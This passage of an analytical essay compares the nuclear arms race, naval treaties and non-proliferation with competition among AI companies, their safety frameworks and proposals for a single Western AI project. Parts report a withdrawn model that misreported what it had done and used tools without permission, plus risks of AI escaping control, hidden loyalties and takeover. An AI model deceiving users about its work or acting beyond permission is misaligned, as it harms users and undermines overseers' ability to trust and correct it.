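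The physicist Niels Bohr hoped that telling Stalin about the bomb before the United States used it could lead to international cooperation. Holloway broadly agreed with Bohr when he began his book but was unconvinced by the time he finished it, though he still thinks openness might have reduced the bitterness that followed. Gordin denies having argued that a friendlier American approach could have prevented the arms race, and says he cannot know what Stalin would have done if the United States had presented its plan differently.

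The two readings are easier to reconcile if we separate whether Stalin would build a bomb from how fast he would build it. Soviet work before August 1945 suggests that he would probably have built one eventually. The acceleration that month suggests that American possession of the bomb led him to build one sooner, though nobody can say how much sooner. Estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies don't settle this, because they still assume the crash programme.

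Even the Soviet program's acceleration after Hiroshima isn't clear evidence of how monopoly affects arms races. Stalin learned from Hiroshima that the United States alone had the bomb, but also that a bomb could work and that a government would use one. He might have hurried just as much if Britain had also tested a bomb that day.

The evidence against deterrence is stronger. The United States had a nuclear monopoly, yet the Soviet Union, which was much poorer and recovering from a devastating war, still raced to catch up. This counts against the hope that a long lead will persuade rivals to give up. It counts less against Bostrom's argument for a singleton, which by his definition could prevent any challenge. The United States could not, because it had nine bombs and no inspectors or spies in the Soviet Union.

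### Two racers and tens of thousands of weapons

The Soviet test also sped up the American weapons program. Gordin argues that it gave powerful new support to people who already wanted to escalate, such as the physicist Edward Teller. Most of the scientists who debated a hydrogen bomb had opposed building it, but in January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would go ahead.

In the summer of 1949, Soviet physicists recommended work on a hydrogen bomb, but Beria was busy with the first atomic test and set the idea aside. After Truman's announcement he immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within weeks. Gordin thinks the Soviet Union would almost certainly have built a hydrogen bomb whatever the Americans did. As with the first bomb, the rival's move explains the timing better than it explains the decision to build.

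The stockpiles grew enormously:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1949 | about 170 | 1, used up in the test |
| 1952 | about 830 | perhaps a tenth as many |
| 1967 | about 31,000 (its peak) | about 8,000 |
| 1986 | about 23,000 | about 40,000 (its peak) |

The Soviet stockpile figures after 1949 are estimates. The American stockpile had already tripled in the year before the Soviet test, so the test didn't start the American build-up. The outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 then persuaded Truman to accept a much larger military budget, and spending roughly tripled within a few years.

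The number of weapons understates how much the American arsenal grew, because hydrogen bombs were much more powerful than atomic bombs. According to Holloway, the arsenal's total explosive force rose from about 70 megatons (millions of tonnes of TNT) in 1953 to thousands of megatons in 1957.

Two countries were responsible for nearly all of this, so having few racers doesn't guarantee a slow race. This agrees with Polborn's result that two can be the worst number. The race also had no set end point. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet leaders decided to match the American numbers. Holloway says they did so mainly because they thought the United States wouldn't otherwise treat them as equals, rather than because they had more targets to hit.

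Having only two main competitors made negotiation easier. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit their missile launchers. But they didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing for more than a decade.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call part of this process the security dilemma. Steps a state takes to make itself safer, such as buying weapons, can make its neighbours less safe. They arm in response, and the first state may end up in more danger than before. This can happen even if nobody wants a war, because a state can see its rival's weapons but not its intentions.

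Stalin wanted the bomb partly for security, but the Soviet test used up his only one and alarmed the United States before he had a usable arsenal. His refusal to be intimidated also alarmed the West. He blockaded West Berlin in 1948 without wanting a war, but the Western powers took his behaviour as proof that he was aggressive, and they formed NATO in 1949.

If both sides want only to be safe, the security dilemma is an assurance game, in which each would stay unarmed if it could be sure the other would too. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence. Nuclear weapons make it hard to tell the difference, because a country that keeps missiles to deter an attack could also use them to start one.

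The Cold War was more than a security dilemma. Bernstein doubts that Stalin seriously intended to expand by force, but in 1950 Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South. Reassuring a rival that wants territory or influence won't end the race, and concessions may encourage that rival. Governments have to choose a policy without knowing whether their rival wants such gains or only security.

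Several historians and strategists have compared this history with competition over AI, and some American advisers want a new Manhattan Project in response to that competition. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees parallels with the nuclear race around 1960 and calls for a détente based on AI arms control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the prospect of one country gaining control of the world through AI could create an intense security dilemma. It adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead.

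The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) disagree about how decisive a lead in AI would be. James Fearon argues that even AGI couldn't give a country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, or a perfect defence against them, so the leader still couldn't invade safely, however rich it became. Karl Mueller replies in effect that beliefs matter as much as facts, since a state that merely feared losing its deterrent might attack first. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think nuclear-style arms control would work poorly for AI. Nuclear weapons need special facilities that outsiders can often see, but military and civilian AI can be identical, so checking one means inspecting the other.

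### Five navies and a ten-year pause

A race between five countries had slowed much sooner. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building expensive new battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, these three countries, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. They scrapped many ships and, with a few exceptions, stopped building battleships for ten years. No higher authority enforced the treaty, but battleships take years to build in large shipyards, so large-scale cheating was hard to hide. The five countries could also divide naval strength among themselves, unlike a single prize.

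The race moved to ships that the Washington treaty controlled less tightly. The treaty limited each cruiser, a smaller type of warship, to 10,000 tons but didn't limit how many a country could have, so navies competed to build cruisers of that size. A 1930 treaty limited cruisers for the three largest navies and extended the pause in battleship building. Many Japanese officers resented having a lower limit than the United States and Britain. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. The treaty had kept five countries out of a battleship race for well over a decade, which shows that the number of competitors doesn't by itself determine whether they race. But it lasted only as long as the countries with smaller shares accepted them.

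### Keeping other countries out of the race

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is a more unequal bargain. It recognises five nuclear powers, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections of its nuclear materials. In return, members get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members, including the five powers, promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming.

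The record is good if measured by how few countries have joined the race. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but today only nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa built a few bombs, dismantled them and then joined the treaty. Holloway said in 2018 that he thought efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons had been "fairly successful".

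The treaty was only one of the reasons more countries did not build nuclear weapons. Bombs are expensive and difficult to build, and Japan, West Germany and others had less need of their own because the United States protected them. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop working towards a bomb. Two dominant powers, each with reasons to keep its allies from going nuclear, thus helped to limit the number of countries in the race. The treaty's inspections also had gaps. Iraq was a member when it began a secret weapons programme, and inspectors discovered how far it had got only after the Gulf War of 1991.

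The treaty did much less to slow the countries already racing. The Soviet stockpile kept growing for about 16 years after the treaty came into force. The world total later fell from around 70,000 weapons in the mid-1980s to about 15,000 by 2018, by Holloway's figures, but most of the drop came after the Cold War ended. None of the five recognised nuclear powers has given up its weapons.

Countries without the bomb have to trust those that have it. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had thousands of Soviet warheads on its soil, although Moscow kept control of launching them. Ukraine sent them to Russia in the 1990s and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

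## How fear of one dominant AI company produced several

The founders of OpenAI also refused to depend on the good intentions of whoever developed advanced AI first. In 2015 that looked likely to be Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind the year before. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* collects many of the founders' emails, which became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of the founders.

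On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. He argued as if a new project would affect only who built AI, and did not address the possibility that another competitor would make everyone hurry.

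In June Altman proposed using the first general AI to empower individuals, which he called the distributed and safest version of the future. But his plan also gave a great deal of power to five people. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires would decide how to use the technology when it wasn't obvious how to use it for the good of the world.

OpenAI launched that December. Musk had insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that it wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. Greg Brockman, another founder, had hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the focus from any one company winning to humanity winning. Within three months it was bidding against DeepMind for staff. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000, because Altman had heard that DeepMind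 was about to make them large counteroffers. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman to pay whatever it took. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news.

Musk has since said that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, didn't take AI safety seriously enough. Readers who commented on the email archive disagree about how much Musk's fear of Page mattered. One thinks it intensified a race in which DeepMind had no real competitor. Another suspects that Musk would have found another reason to start his own project, since ambitious people tend to think they can do the most important job better than anyone else.

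It is clearer that OpenAI eventually made Google hurry. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and within months Google had merged its two main AI laboratories. Google had once been far ahead. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, estimated that one of those laboratories had about 100,000 graphics chips, while Facebook's had 15,000 to 20,000. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with that kind of margin can be careful and still win, and a close rival removes that margin. Nobody knows whether Google would have used its lead for safety.

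### The argument over an "AGI dictatorship"

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders thought they needed far more money for computing than donations were likely to bring, and they discussed turning OpenAI into a company. Musk wanted more than half the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps 16 people and his influence fell to about a quarter. Brockman and Sutskever would not accept any arrangement that might leave one person with absolute control of AGI.

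On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He said OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. Sutskever and Brockman shared this fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They expected him to keep control once AGI was close, even if he didn't intend to at the time. Stalin had similar grounds for doubting the Baruch Plan, under which the United States would have given up its bombs only in the last stage. The email also told Altman that Sutskever and Brockman couldn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

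Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. They could either continue it as a nonprofit or do something else. He left the board in February 2018. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that the power struggle led to Altman becoming chief executive. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019.

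The founders spent weeks discussing how to divide the shares and board seats. They could have divided those, but they couldn't find a way to divide the final say over AGI. One proposal would have given Musk control for two or three years and then guaranteed that power would be spread more widely. Taking turns worked for the fishermen at Alanya, who knew that each turn would last a day, but if AGI had arrived during Musk's turn, others might have been unable to end it.

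### Three more companies

Later disagreements at OpenAI produced more competitors. Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. They believed that models would keep improving as they got larger and that safety therefore needed more attention, and they preferred building a company around that view to continuing to argue for it at OpenAI. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but kept it for research. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Claude and what the public could use.

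Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it has since merged with SpaceX, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. He said he wanted to offer a third option besides Google and OpenAI, and that an AI that sought truth above all would be safer. He set up the company the same month he signed an open letter asking every AI lab to pause its most advanced training for six months.

Sutskever took part in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. He left the following May and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure wouldn't rush it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that several safety researchers resigned from OpenAI in 2024, worried that release dates were taking precedence over safety. Safe Superintelligence has no customers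 to compete for, but it is still competing with the other companies to build superintelligence, and it needs investors who believe it can win.

Only OpenAI and xAI were founded mainly in response to another company's dominance. The founders of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence were more concerned about how to develop AI safely. Fear of concentrated power therefore explains part of why more companies joined the race, and distrust between people who all worried about safety explains much of the rest. Money and ambition presumably mattered in every case.

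OpenAI started five years after DeepMind, and Anthropic eleven years after it, yet both caught up, so a lead in 2015 was evidently less permanent than Altman and Musk feared when they founded OpenAI. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants to a market can learn from the leader's research, and that this often outweighs the advantage of being first. A lead might last longer, however, once AI can improve itself.

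### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI tried to limit the harm it might do by competing. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

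In the 2013 race model, this is the useful kind of merger, because the leader gains a close follower's skill and loses a threat. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which projects shared its values, and the founders of several rivals had started them because they disagreed with OpenAI about those values. OpenAI came closest to such a merger in November 2023, when the board that had just dismissed Altman asked Anthropic about combining the two companies. They did not merge, and Altman returned within days.

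The clause has since become less prominent, though OpenAI hasn't formally repealed it. The new principles in Altman's *Our principles* (2026) omit it, and Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Yet the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by critics of the company's 2025 restructuring, lists the commitment as having survived. The new principles mention periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This promise is weaker because it has no trigger and lets OpenAI resume competing afterwards. Altman writes that the company will be transparent about when and why its principles change, but he doesn't explain the omission.

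Musk's lawsuit might have tested whether anyone can enforce founding promises like these. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers described the suit as a rival's attempt to slow the company down. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. The jurors didn't rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure, as Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam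 Altman* (2026).

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Most leading AI companies now publish a framework describing which abilities would make a model dangerous and how they would respond. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing such a model. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it creates a new kind of threat, such as an AI that can break into many well-defended systems by itself. A model at this level needs safeguards during development too, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified them.

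The framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other company. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the danger once such a system is available.

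This is a reasonable argument about deliberate misuse. Suppose a rival's unguarded model gives terrorists a 4% chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack. A second unguarded model might raise that to only 4.5%, because most of the attackers already have what they need. The argument is much weaker if the danger is that a model escapes its makers' control. If each unguarded model has an independent 4% chance of escaping, adding a second nearly doubles the total risk, to 7.8%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out lowering its safeguards in that case, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

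The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents one kind of race to the bottom. Two companies that both followed it couldn't keep undercutting each other's protections. But a third company that had made no such promise could lead both to weaken their protections almost to its own level.

Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI, which had previously said it wouldn't release any model above "medium risk", would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. A commentator in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* thought the document "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical models. This exception for rivals' releases may still make some promises easier to keep. By Askell and colleagues' reasoning, a company is more likely to be careful if it has less to lose when its rivals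 aren't. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back only because each can start racing if the other does.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. By October 2024, the policy had an exception much like the one OpenAI adopted six months later. In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause even if others didn't. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic would still delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

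Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. The company also found it harder than expected to tell when a model had become dangerous, and governments had done less than it had hoped. Chris Painter of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, welcomed the reports but told Time that the change suggested safety methods weren't keeping up with the models. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment that raised the alarm.

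Gan's model only partly supports Kaplan's argument, since a lab that slows down alone still makes a catastrophe less likely. But the careful lab gives up most of its chance of winning, and the model assumes that its rivals are just as good at safety, which Anthropic presumably doubts. The new condition about leading the race may also rarely apply, because in a close race each company can sincerely believe that another is ahead or soon will be.

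### The model OpenAI didn't release

Competition doesn't always force companies to lower their standards, as OpenAI showed in the summer of 2026. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month it announced a pause in some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

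OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It used the time to isolate its training systems better and monitor them more closely. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that warning shots, meaning disasters short of the worst, won't slow the race to AGI, but this one did slow OpenAI, if only for weeks.

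OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to release a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper the new model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

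The cancellation is evidence against a simple race to the bottom. OpenAI gave up a product that was better at finishing long tasks and at writing, and no law is known to have required it to. But it gave up fairly little, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before the report, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*. Safety and profit also largely aligned, since few businesses want an agent that misreports its work and uses software without permission. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that was dangerous only to other people.

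There were several other pressures. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, the heads of several AI companies had just backed a joint slowdown, and AI systems had been reported misbehaving all summer. The cancellation also doesn't show that the arms race had slowed. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer, and it expected those models to be even more capable. A company can keep the same release standards while building more powerful systems as fast as before.

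### Whether a careful leader raises everyone's standards

Anthropic justifies competing by arguing that it can start what it calls a race to the top. A company with both excellent models and good safety practices would show that the two are compatible, and its rivals would then have to match those practices to keep their customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators. If this is right, a new competitor can make the race safer, provided it is more careful than the others and strong enough for them to notice.

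Some practices clearly spread. OpenAI published the first version of its framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that two of its internal safety reports parallel Anthropic's, and that its criteria for which risks to track draw partly on Meta's framework. By March 2025, METR (2025) could link to frameworks from a wide range of companies, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

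Companies copied the practice of publishing a safety framework more readily than they adopted strict commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. Even so, the scores suggest that a company could join this race to the top with weak commitments. Exceptions that allow a company to loosen its safeguards when rivals are careless also spread, and Anthropic had one before OpenAI did.

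It is also hard to know how much of the copying came from competition. Most of the twelve frameworks followed a 2024 summit in Seoul, where governments asked companies to commit to publishing them. Lawmakers have since begun to build the frameworks into reporting requirements. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic's example may have shown governments what to ask for, but pressure from customers and staff had not led the other companies to match it.

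In August 2026, OpenAI set an example by pausing some of its training, just after Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down.

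## The proposal to merge Western AI development into one project

A company that pauses can't make its rivals pause too. Some people would solve this by combining the competing Western companies into a single project or closing all but the leader. The idea has had some official support. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its top recommendation, according to Berg and Ho's *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025).

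### Three versions of the project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a single project in 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and the government might work with them as the Pentagon works with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

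Aschenbrenner supports heavy government involvement in AI, though he would almost never recommend it for an industry. He thinks start-ups can't keep Chinese spies out, and he doesn't want a chief executive to command what could be the world's most powerful weapon. He argues that governments at least have courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders, while AI companies' special governance arrangements had already failed the first time they were tested. He also thinks a single project could use part of its lead to make AI safe, which competing companies could do only by agreeing to slow down together. He would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they didn't build superintelligence themselves.

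Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, describe a narrower plan. One body would carry out pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and test the resulting models for catastrophic dangers. Private companies would adapt and sell the models. In a fuller version, from the online discussion of Forethought's analysis, the central body couldn't do any other work, including selling products or lobbying politicians, and more than five companies would compete for customers. Western companies would no longer race to train bigger models. But the central body would also train AI agents to help with its own research, so it would have some of the most valuable systems before anyone else did.

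The philosopher William MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies. His plan, in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, borrows from Intelsat, the organisation that governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, four English-speaking allies, and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban anyone from using more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model without the project's approval.

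The United States would have 52% of the votes. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone and block major decisions, but it couldn't make a major decision alone. Every founder would also have a switch that could shut down the project's data centres.

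MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly, because even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. He has become more hesitant because he now thinks it more likely that AI's self-improvement will be fairly modest, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI that does what they intend.

None of these projects existed by May 2026. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts were holding up by then, but that the companies hadn't merged, Congress hadn't spent trillions and the democracies hadn't formed a coalition. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later. The idea still has supporters well outside the national-security world. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs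 shouldn't control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for government control.

### Fewer racers in the West

In December 2024, Hadshar and Davidson published the most detailed analysis of a merger. They agree that it would reduce racing between Western companies, but they expect the benefit to be smaller than it first appears, because teams inside the project might still compete with each other and regulation might slow separate companies almost as well. Competition also does some good, since rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

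The effect on China is harder to predict. A merger would pool the American companies' chips, which could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution later. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring future models forward by about a year. If the government also spent the same share of national income as it did on the Apollo programme, about $244 billion a year, the project could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4 by the end of 2027. Its data centre would draw more electricity than New York City does on average. These figures assume plenty of political support and no war over Taiwan, which could interrupt the supply of chips.

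Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons why the lead might not grow. China might merge its own companies in response, and might do it faster. An American project could become bureaucratic, and fewer independent teams might produce fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Even with a longer lead, a government that had merged its companies to beat China could find it politically difficult to slow down.

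One reader, John Wentworth, thought the proposal left out the most important point, that a merger would greatly slow progress. His example was nuclear fusion, where supporters of one very large type of reactor won most government funding for about half a century and, in his view, crowded out better designs. Another reader replied that fusion was slow because it needed better magnets and electronics. If Wentworth is right, a merger would give everyone more time to make AI safe, but it would also shorten the lead that was supposed to give the United States time to be cautious.

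### Whether one project is harder to rob

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is almost enough reason for a government project. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has effectively copied the model. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from intelligence agencies.

A merged project would also be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson expect that China would try harder to break in and might start sooner, before the project had finished building its defences. Heavy government funding could even make the project harder to guard, by increasing the number of employees a spy could bribe. Three companies with 100 employees each have 300 in total, while a crash programme might have 1,000.

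In one reader's example, which uses invented numbers, a spy agency has a 50% chance of stealing from one merged project, and splitting its efforts among three companies might reduce its chance against each to 33%. The chance that at least one theft succeeds would then be 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. By this arithmetic, three companies are safer than one project only if the chance of theft from each is below about 21%, or if the merged project attracts attacks determined enough to raise the chance of theft from it above 70%.

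When readers worried about the least secure company, Hadshar replied that security only has to be good enough, and that the US government could probably protect two to five companies to a high standard. She and Davidson think a merger is more likely to keep models from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try.

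### One project with nobody to check it

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have experts who can recognise and expose misconduct at rival companies, and the companies have to sell their best systems or lose customers. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. Its leaders might give an AI secret loyalties (a hidden tendency to serve them over everyone else), and fewer outsiders would know enough to find out. The project would also work closely with the government, nearly merging two centres of power. Hadshar and Davidson think this concentration of power would make a coup, and even a permanent dictatorship, more likely.

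A law could require the project to sell access to its models and submit to inspection. But with no competitors to force it to sell, the project would do so only as long as the law lasted. Hadshar and Davidson hadn't seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring such rules.

In his essay comparing such a project to Tolkien's ring, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that even well-meaning leaders might become dangerous. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can object or withdraw their help. The leaders of a dominant project would escape this pressure. Even if they stayed kind, everyone else would live at their mercy, which he compares to having a kind slave-owner. He thinks an international coalition would be better, but not fully legitimate unless citizens had agreed to it. Having a few projects instead of one could ease much of his worry if they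 didn't collude. He calls his essay deliberately one-sided and allows that a single project might still be the best choice available.

Aschenbrenner also fears a coup, but from the companies. He thinks individual chief executives might be able to overthrow the government if private labs built superintelligence. He therefore disagrees with Hadshar and Davidson about whether the constitution would restrain a government for longer than competition would restrain a company. A merger under government control would keep the constitutional restraint but give up most of the competition.

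Hadshar and Davidson say they are very uncertain about their verdict. They are more confident that nobody should be sure a merger would be good, and that a well-run version of either arrangement would be much better than a badly run version of the other.

### What readers said about losing control of AI

The strongest objection came from a reader who compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn. Some balls are safe AIs and others are AIs that escape human control. If a single bad ball could ruin everything, people should draw as few as possible and inspect each one carefully. More projects mean more draws, even if the projects aren't racing.

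Davidson answered that one good project might rescue everyone else by finding a reliable way to control AI and sharing it, or by producing such clear evidence of danger that other companies had to change course. The two views give very different results if each project independently has an 80% chance of building a safe AI. With one project, the chance of a good outcome is 80% under either view. With five, it is 33% if one bad AI is enough for disaster, but above 99.9% if one good AI is enough to prevent it. Real projects use similar methods and would probably make similar mistakes, so the number of projects should matter less than this example suggests, whichever view is right.

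Davidson thought the good project would matter more for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. The reader doubted that companies would give valuable discoveries to their competitors. The reader later added that companies had since released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this was discouraging, but he didn't expect an ordinary government project to do much better. He had also become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

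Another reader argued that the whole case against merging depends on believing that AI is unlikely to take over, because people can abuse AI's power only if they control it. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and they acknowledge that they haven't modelled how this risk compares with the danger of concentrated power.

Whether a merger is worthwhile can depend on how likely an AI takeover is without one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a merger would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter, but would create a 5% chance of dictatorship if people stayed in control. If the takeover risk without a merger is 8%, the merger cuts it by 2 percentage points and adds 4.7 points of dictatorship risk. If the takeover risk is 40%, the merger cuts it by 10 points and adds 3.5 points of dictatorship risk. Someone who thinks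 the two outcomes are equally bad should oppose the merger in the first case and support it in the second.

Hadshar replied that a higher estimate of takeover risk doesn't settle whether to merge, because a merger might intensify the race with China. She is right that a higher estimate only magnifies the merger's effect on that risk, whether the merger raises or lowers it. If the merger raised the risk of takeover by a quarter, someone who put that risk at 40% would have more reason to oppose it than someone who put it at 8%.

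### Competition policy and safety

Even without a government merger, the market may leave only a few companies. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, point out that an advanced model costs an enormous amount to train but very little to provide to each extra customer. Suppose training costs $10 billion, serving customers costs nothing, and customers will pay $15 billion in total. One company would make a profit of $5 billion, but two that split the market evenly would each lose $2.5 billion. If customers will pay $25 billion, two companies can both make a profit. Hadshar and Davidson use the same reasoning to argue that rising costs needn't reduce the industry to a single company.

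Competition authorities normally want new companies to be able to enter a market easily, because newcomers bring lower prices and better products. Vipra and Korinek argue that in AI, newcomers can also start a race to the bottom on safety, and that a few companies are easier to monitor than many. If a responsible developer held a monopoly, society would have more time to understand the technology and regulate it.

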